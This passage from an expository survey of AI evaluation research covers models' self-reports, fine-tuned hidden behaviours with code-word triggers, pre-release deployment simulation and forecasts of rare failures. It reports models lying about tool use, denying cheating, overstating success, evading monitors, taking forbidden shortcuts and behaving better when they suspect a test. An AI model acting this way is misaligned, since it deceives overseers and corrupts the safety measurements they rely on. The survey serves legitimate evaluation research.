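Explaining what counted as cheating could make the denial worse. A Gemini model at first predicted that it would cheat on 75% of exam questions. When the researchers spelled out that cheating meant picking a wrong answer to get more points, its prediction fell to zero.

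Blandfort and Pawar tried out on language models several survey techniques for getting people to admit to embarrassing behavior. In a list experiment, respondents say only how many behaviors on a list they would engage in. Researchers then compare answers to lists with and without the sensitive item to find out how common it is. This method produced no useful signal with language models. A slangy question that presented the behavior as normal got informative answers about tool misuse from one model, but not from the others.

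If a developer has to ask at all, Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking about AI agents in general. This reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. On the tool-misuse evaluation, those answers were still 35 points too low.

### Larger models and spotless records

The larger models showed no detectable gain in self-knowledge over the smaller ones. On the four evaluations used for the comparison, their direct self-reports scored 0.02 higher (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.17), so a small improvement is still possible. Their predictions from the exact items scored 0.36, against 0.32 for the smaller models, but the larger models did as well when asked about agents in general.

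Blandfort and Pawar left agentic evaluations, where models carry out tasks with tools, out of the comparison because a correlation needs variation and some of the larger models' behavior barely varied there. In the blackmail and related scenarios, for example, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never took the harmful action under any of 24 conditions, with 20 runs each. A model that correctly predicted it would never take the harmful action in these tests would therefore have received no credit.

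A model's self-report might match its behavior in tests and still be wrong about real use. Blandfort and Pawar could not rule out evaluation awareness, meaning that a model recognizes it is or may be under test. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could have a clean test record and give a reassuring self-report, but neither would show what it does when it thinks the situation is real.

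### A moving target

Training could give models the self-knowledge they lack, but training a model to predict its behavior can also change that behavior. Suppose a model gives way to users 30% of the time, and its developer trains it to say so. If the training lowers the true rate to 20%, the model will still report 30%. The developer can measure the new rate and retrain, but the rate may change again. The process ends only when a round of training leaves the rate unchanged.

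Blandfort and Pawar observed this problem when they trained four models on the models' own answers to yes-or-no questions about behavior. They measured how much more often a model endorsed a behavior when that meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". Training shifted this gap by an average of 27 percentage points in Llama 3.3 70B, but by only 5 in Gemma 4 31B. After training, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions correlated at 0.95 with its old behavior and 0.85 with its new behavior. Even the 0.85 was higher than the correlation of 0.76 before training.

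After training, Gemma's self-reports on the discrimination evaluation improved by 0.41, but some of that gain arose because its behavior had become more like that of other models and so easier for anyone to predict. Subtracting this effect left a gain of 0.29. All four models still showed some gain on this evaluation after this correction, but none improved broadly across evaluations.

Blandfort and Pawar also repeated the 2024 style of training. It raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting its response to a single prompt from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation for its self-reported tendencies only went from 0.18 to 0.19. They suggest that a model computes its response to a prompt while processing it, so training can teach it to report that response, but that a rate across many situations may not be represented in any single computation. They did not look inside the models to check this.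 CHIVE's trained predictors did generalize to held-out settings, but their task was to judge how a particular edit would affect a transcript they were given.

### When stated preferences match behavior

Other studies found a close match between what models say and what they do. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) asked five leading models which recipient they preferred in every pair of 72 potential donation recipients. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models which of two recipients a user should donate to. The rank correlation between preferences and advice was 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they liked less.

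The link was much weaker when the models had a task to do. They answered reading questions after being told that correct answers would win money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, by less than one percentage point. One tended to be less accurate for them, and two showed no clear relationship. On longer tasks with tools, Slama and colleagues found no effect, but they tested only ten recipients per model and could have missed a small effect. *Value Leakage* (2026), however, reports that how long models persist in an agentic task depends on who receives the resulting donation. But *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between preferences and behavior in seven models, although their stated choices were consistent enough to predict 94% of further choices.

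The high correlations for donation advice are less surprising because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are almost the same question, and neither requires the model to admit to anything bad. Both also call for a comparison, which seems to be easier than giving a rate. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models which of two situations was more likely to make them act in a certain way, the correlation was 0.22, compared with 0.04 for direct self-reports.

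Slama and colleagues wanted to know whether preferences show up in behavior, so they did not check whether one model's preferences would predict another model's advice equally well. If all five models preferred the same charities, the correlations could be very high even if no model had any information specific to itself.

Broad questions about character predict behavior less well, even when the behavior is also advice. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) had 25 models rate statements about the kind of advice they give, then asked them for advice in concrete dilemmas. Every model rated itself in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. This contrast is only suggestive, because a rating from 1 to 7 does not translate directly into a percentage. The models'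 self-ratings also often failed to predict which models would give more impulsive advice, which is better evidence.

People's answers also depend on the question. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han et al., 2026) notes that broad personality traits only weakly predict specific behavior in humans, and that questions about a specific intention predict it substantially better. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) criticizes earlier studies for relying heavily on forced choices between two options, since the measured gap between stated preferences and behavior depends on how researchers ask. But a specific question is not enough when the honest answer is embarrassing, as the blanket denials about tool misuse show.

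### Reports of a hidden behavior

A narrower kind of self-report has worked better. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tried to get models to describe behavior that fine-tuning had given them. They used eight versions of Qwen3-14B, seven of which had a hidden behavior. One switched to French after a rare code word, and another had been trained on poisonous fish recipes.

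Their method trains a small add-on, called an adapter, for each model. They first find a pattern associated with the new behavior by comparing the model's activations on its fine-tuning data with those on ordinary prompts. They then train the adapter to keep this pattern active while the model answers general questions such as "Is there anything unusual about how you respond?" They also train it to keep the model describing the behavior in English instead of performing it.

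The method succeeded on 66% of questions on average, compared with 39% for an earlier method that uses one adapter for all models. A question counted as a success if any of five answers described the behavior, which is a generous standard. A method whose answers were each right only 20% of the time would succeed on 67% of questions. About 29% of all answers described a wrong behavior, down from 59% with the earlier method, so an auditor would still have to follow up many false leads.

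The reports seem to reflect what the model has learned, not just what its training data contains. Kutsyk and Zieliński applied the method at several stages of training on the French code word. Early on, when the model had seen some of the data but rarely switched to French, the success rate was at most 8%. Once it had mostly learned to switch, the rate rose above 50%. Some reports also went beyond the training examples. A model trained to give false answers to trivia questions correctly reported that it tends to say untrue things in general. An AI judge classified many reports as broad in this way, but human raters agreed in only about 30% of the cases they checked.

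The adapter helps a model name one distinctive behavior that recent training gave it, while in *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar asked ordinary models how often they would do something under different conditions. The method also needs the fine-tuning data, so it is better suited to checking a known round of training than to finding a tendency of unknown origin. A report could also count as correct without naming the trigger. From "I give harmful advice", a tester would know what to look for but would still have to discover that the model does it when a prompt mentions the sea.

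## Forecasts from real conversations, checked after release

Old conversations with a chatbot are a good source of test situations because some of its millions of users will bring up things a tester may never think of. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called Deployment Simulation, in which an unreleased model answers messages that people sent to its predecessor. The developer uses the answers to forecast how often the new model will misbehave, then checks the forecast after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) used conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series to forecast the behavior of three of them.

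### Old situations and new answers

The method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model and cut each one off after a message from the user. The part that remains is the prefix.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have an automated auditor search the replies for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. Have a grader model count each known kind. The rate it finds is the forecast.
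5. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real conversations.

Let $Y$ be the old model, $X$ the new one and $D_Y$ the mix of prefixes that $Y$'s users produce. Let $g(h,a)$ be 1 if the grader flags reply $a$ to prefix $h$, and 0 otherwise. The forecast is

$$r(X \to Y) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim D_Y,\; a \sim X(\cdot \mid h)}\bigl[g(h,a)\bigr].$$

The real rate $r(X)$ has the same formula with $D_X$ in place of $D_Y$.

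This is off-policy evaluation, with $Y$ as the logging policy and $X$ as the target policy. Usually the analyst has only the logging policy's actions and has to correct for this with importance weights. Here the developer discards the old replies and samples new ones from $X$, so it doesn't matter if $Y$ would never have written them. This works because the grader judges the reply itself. By contrast, a hospital can compute which dose a new policy recommends, but it can't generate the patient's response. Because the grader judges only the reply, the method doesn't measure what users do with a harmful one.

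The situations still come from the old policy. People may bring different tasks to a better model, and a long prefix contains replies the new model might not have written, as in tests that start partway through a transcript. The method also simulates only one reply, so it misses how a user would react. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

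### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

The data came from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. It excluded API traffic, conversations with attachments, and conversations from business customers or from users who had not agreed to this use of their data. The grader checked for 20 kinds of misbehavior, including hateful content and false claims about having used a tool.

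Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 in advance. After the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
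|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts it had indicated were untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The real rate of this behavior in GPT-5.4 was 21 times the forecast, the largest error for that model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a much smaller median error, a factor of 1.5, across the three models.

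A developer may mainly want to know whether a behavior will become more or less common. OpenAI usually estimates this with challenging prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. These prompts cover only nine kinds of disallowed content. Across the three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of one of these nine kinds changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the challenging prompts. Over all 20 kinds of misbehavior, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of such changes.

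With only 13 cases, getting 12 right is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 64%. Only four of the 13 forecasts were for GPT-5.4, and all four were correct. For the 14 smaller changes, forecasts from the simulation were right in eight cases and those from the challenging prompts in nine, so neither method did much better than chance.

Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. The simplest alternative is to assume that each rate will stay where it was with the previous model. The simulation came closer for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it would be better). The score was based on how probable each forecast made the observed counts. For a forecast $p$ and $K$ incidents in $N$ replies, the loss is

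$$-\frac{1}{N}\bigl(K \ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\bigr).$$

This gives common behaviors far more influence than rare ones. The simulation did worse overall mainly because of two bad forecasts, for untrue facts and calculator hacking. Without the forecast for untrue facts, it would have been ahead on average, so the result doesn't show that simulation is useless. But the result is no evidence that a developer with last year's rates would have learned more overall from the simulation.

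Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where it matters most, coming closer than a forecast of no change for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favors the simulation, because choosing only those behaviors guarantees that a forecast of no change is off by at least that factor. The developer also can't tell in advance which behaviors will change that much.

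The logarithms of the forecast and real rates have a reported correlation of 0.91 across all three releases, mostly because some kinds of misbehavior are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes no change.

The check after release also can't reveal the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses half of all lies about tools, it does so in both the simulated and the real conversations, and the forecast still looks accurate. To detect deception, the grader often relies on the model's written reasoning, so it would miss more if future models stopped writing down their intentions.

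### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the prefixes are out of date or because the simulation differs from the real product. To separate the two, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own users after the release. The total error is then a product:

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

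The first factor on the right compares old prefixes with new ones in the same simulation. The second compares the simulation with the real product on the new model's own traffic. The factors can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other below.

Most of the large errors came from the second factor. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold, so for calculator hacking, the simulation must have made the rate at least eight times too low. Williams and colleagues think this happened mainly because they generated replies with different software from the real product's, a problem they have since fixed. This is encouraging because a developer can fix its own software before the next release, even though it can't obtain future conversations in advance.

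More recent prefixes may also help. For the typical behavior, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Some of that variation may come from OpenAI's changes to the product's instructions, so it's unclear how much recent prefixes would improve the forecasts' accuracy.

### Simulated tools

Imitating the product is hardest when the model uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and its next action depends on files and network services that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model work on the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

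OpenAI therefore had another language model play the part of the tools. It tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which its own employees had used a coding agent based on GPT-5.4. The simulating model had access to:

- the original session, so that an identical command could get an identical result
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
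- read-only versions of network services

In a test of realism, GPT-5.4 was given a real continuation and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A better detector might still find differences, and realistic simulations can give inaccurate rates, as the world models for robots showed.

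In the more direct check, GPT-5.4 redid its own sessions with simulated tools and misbehaved at rates close to the real ones. But this is the easiest case, because the new run often resembles the old one and the simulator can reuse the recorded results. Williams and colleagues note that the original session is less useful when a new model takes a very different path. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the study doesn't report GPT-5.5's real rates, so this forecast is unchecked.

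### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, when volunteers got free access to older ChatGPT models in exchange for sharing what they wrote. Forecasts from 100,000 WildChat prefixes were off by an average factor of 2.44 for the three GPT-5 models, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data.

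Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that WildChat also revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, at a rate similar to that in real use. This behavior first appeared with GPT-5.1, so it could not have been copied from the old conversations. Grading without the models' written reasoning, as an outsider would usually have to, made the average error only somewhat larger.

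The errors were much larger for behavior involving tools and longer tasks, such as lying about what a tool returned. WildChat contains little such work, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. Newer public data could help. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions, some of them public, and found severe cases of overstating success in around 2%. Evading a monitor was about as common. The study measured past behavior, but similar sessions could supply prefixes for forecasts.

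An outsider can run WildChat prefixes through any company's model, but only the company has the real conversations needed to check the result. Sheahan and Carroll could make this check only for OpenAI's models.

### When a model suspects a test

Real prefixes also have the advantage of not looking like a test. Evaluation awareness can make test results misleading, and more testing doesn't fix this. Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time when it thinks the situation is real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 99% of test runs, the measured rate will be 0.05%. If it suspects one in 5% of real conversations, the real rate will be 4.75%, or 95 times as high. More test runs would only make the 0.05% estimate more precise. The tester has the same problem as an analyst whose records almost never contain the relevant situation.

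Williams and colleagues measured awareness in three ways. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read whole transcripts and judged whether each came from real use or from a test. Monitors also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as intended) and for any thoughts about how it was being overseen. The comparison tests included deception scenarios, coding benchmarks and mathematics problems.

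| | Real use | Simulation | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector says "test" | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99–100% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% | 0% |
| Reasoning considers oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9–76.0% | 0.8–29.1% |

The detector relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. It also flagged some real conversations, often because users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Its verdicts show what the model can recognize when asked, which may be more than it takes into account during a task.

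Even with similar averages, the model may treat the two settings differently in the conversations that matter for safety. Its reasoning mentioned an alignment test 2.6 times as often in real use as in the simulation. A reply to the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that this is because tool errors and other surprises make models suspicious, and the simulation without simulated tools has fewer of them. Agents may also be most likely to do something harmful when these surprises occur.

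For coding agents, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) instead builds a test environment that imitates an AI company's internal systems. Models suspect they are being tested much less often in this environment than in the standard version of the auditing software it is based on.

Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model behave better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose substantially improved its results, while telling it a wrong purpose made them substantially worse. A model that guesses the wrong purpose can therefore look less safe than it is.

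Test awareness is high in current models. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, internal signs of it were connected to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little about how the model would have behaved without this awareness. Without that information, a reader can't tell how far to adjust the audit's results, or even in which direction.

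In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured this effect on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, by adding a sentence to a task saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the share for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if other tests are as easy to recognize as this one was with the added sentence, they could make Fable 5.2 seem to misbehave about a fifth as often as it does.

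### No failures in n trials

Even a perfectly realistic simulation will miss behavior that is rare enough. If a model fails with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

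For ten trials the exact bound is 26%, while $3/n$ gives 30%. For a hundred or more trials the two are almost the same. After a million replies without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 3 in a million. At that rate, a service that sends a billion replies a day could still have 3,000 failures a day. A developer would need 30 million replies without a failure to bring the bound down to one in ten million.

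The bound assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the grader detects every failure. If the grader detects only half of them, the bound doubles to $6/n$.

Discovering a new kind of misbehavior takes more data than this, because an auditor may overlook a single odd reply. Williams and colleagues assumed that their auditor would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. Allowing for up to ten new kinds, they calculated that it would then find every kind more common than 2.9 in 100,000, a limit nearly seven times as high as $3/n$. The auditor found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real conversations. There is little evidence that it would have detected a new kind, since calculator hacking is the only one it is known to be able to find, and that was fairly common.

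OpenAI says its simulations can't measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. It still uses tests designed to provoke serious failures, but these don't show how often the failures would happen in ordinary use.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

A clean sample contains more information than the $3/n$ rule uses. A model may refuse two dangerous requests but have a one in a thousand chance of answering the first and a one in a billion chance of answering the second. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure this chance for each prompt in a sample and use the highest values to predict the highest chance in a much larger set.

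They convert each probability $p$ to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. Statistical theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share $S$ of prompts above a given score should fall roughly in a straight line:

$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b, \qquad a < 0.$$

They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. One consequence is that $-\ln p$ for the worst prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose that the worst prompt in 100 typically gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and the worst in 1,000 once in 1,000 tries. Then $-\ln p$ has gone from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of three quarters, and the forecast repeats that factor:

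| Number of prompts | Chance of a harmful answer to the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 49 |

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several Claude models. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings for the worst prompt, the forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores.

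A factor of ten is a large error if a release depends on the answer. The results can also change with the sample, because only ten prompts determine the line. Most of the tests measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out other ways to give the same instructions. In a smaller test that counted any reply containing a key word, the method was correct 75% of the time in predicting when the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

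The largest sets were at most a thousand times the size of the sample, since checking a forecast for billions of prompts would take too much compute. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue beyond that size, but have not tested this. They also drew the sample and the larger sets from the same source, so they tested only what happens as the number of prompts grows.

### Searching for rare outputs

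Another approach is to search for failures deliberately, sample them more often than they would normally occur, and correct the estimate for the oversampling. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied how to estimate the probability that a small language model produces a specific token when prompts come from a precisely specified distribution. One of their methods was importance sampling over prompts. Suppose that one prompt in a million triggers the token, and a search finds a way to sample prompts so that one in ten does. Each triggering prompt then gets a weight of 1/100,000, because such prompts are now 100,000 times as common. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 100 of them, giving an estimate of 100 × 1/100,000 ÷ 1,000, or one in a million. Without the search, it would take about a million prompts to find one.

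This method fails if the search finds no triggering prompt, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that this often happens for the rarest outputs, making the estimate zero. The method also requires the exact probability of each prompt, which nobody knows for real users. Wu and Hilton's other approach fits a distribution to the model's internal values and extends it to rare outputs, so it doesn't need a triggering prompt. The later study found that a version of this approach mostly overestimates the probability of rare events. That version first transforms the internal values so that they are uncorrelated, but they can still depend on each other, which distorts the estimates. Overestimates can waste an auditor's time, but they are a less serious error than an estimate of zero, which can hide a real danger.

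Later methods have been tested on larger models and broader behavior:

- *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) learns which questions a model is likely to get wrong, samples more of them and corrects for this. It estimated error rates between 0.1% and 0.01% with a relative standard error of about 1%. Those rates are still much higher than one in 200,000.
- *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) looks for rare answers to a given prompt instead of rare prompts. It samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, in which harmful answers are common, and reweights them to fit the original. It then predicts the risk from unseen prompts, but it tested this on prompts from the same pool of 309 questions and their paraphrases.
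- Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, approach a rare event in stages and need only a model's replies, so they could test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The staged method works for behavior that comes in degrees, such as extremely long replies. If one prompt in ten gets a reply of over 1,000 tokens, the method generates more prompts like those. If one in ten of the new prompts gets a reply of over 2,000 tokens, the probability of a reply that long is about one in 100, and after six such stages the estimate is one in a million. The method can take as few as 200 replies. It would be harder to use for behavior that either happens or doesn't, such as leaking a password, because there may be no intermediate stages to guide the search.

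Eshra and colleagues generate their prompts artificially and warn that their results do not estimate how often the behavior occurs in real use. Generating the prompts differently changes the probabilities for the same model. The estimates can show which of two models is more prone to a behavior on the same artificial prompts, but a developer needs a realistic mix of prompts to estimate how many users will see it.

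### New abilities and tools

All of these methods start from a given source of prompts, so they provide little information about situations missing from that source. Suppose a new model can make payments and its predecessor could not. A developer replays a million old conversations and finds no unauthorized payments. By the $3/n$ rule, the rate is probably below 3 in a million, but only for conversations in which nobody could ask for a payment. If people use the new tool in 10% of conversations after release, the overall rate of unauthorized payments could be anything from 0 to 10%. This is another overlap problem, with missing situations instead of missing actions.

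Searching harder doesn't help if the search covers only the old kinds of conversation, and neither does extrapolating from the worst old prompts, because the extrapolation covers only rarer examples of the same kinds of request. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their good results across the GPT-5 series are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. Simulating tools doesn't solve this, because old sessions don't show how people would use a tool that didn't exist yet.

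People may also change their behavior without any new tool. They give a more capable model longer and harder tasks, and those who want to misuse it adapt their requests to whatever works. A small trial release can supply the missing conversations, but early users may differ from later ones, and the trial would probably miss a very rare failure.

OpenAI had this kind of problem with a model that could work on its own for a long time. After a series of incidents, the company stopped using the model internally and built new tests from the failures. It concluded that tests should match the length and variety of real tasks. Improving the model's results on the new tests also made the model safer when OpenAI resumed using it, but the company could write those tests only after the failures had happened.
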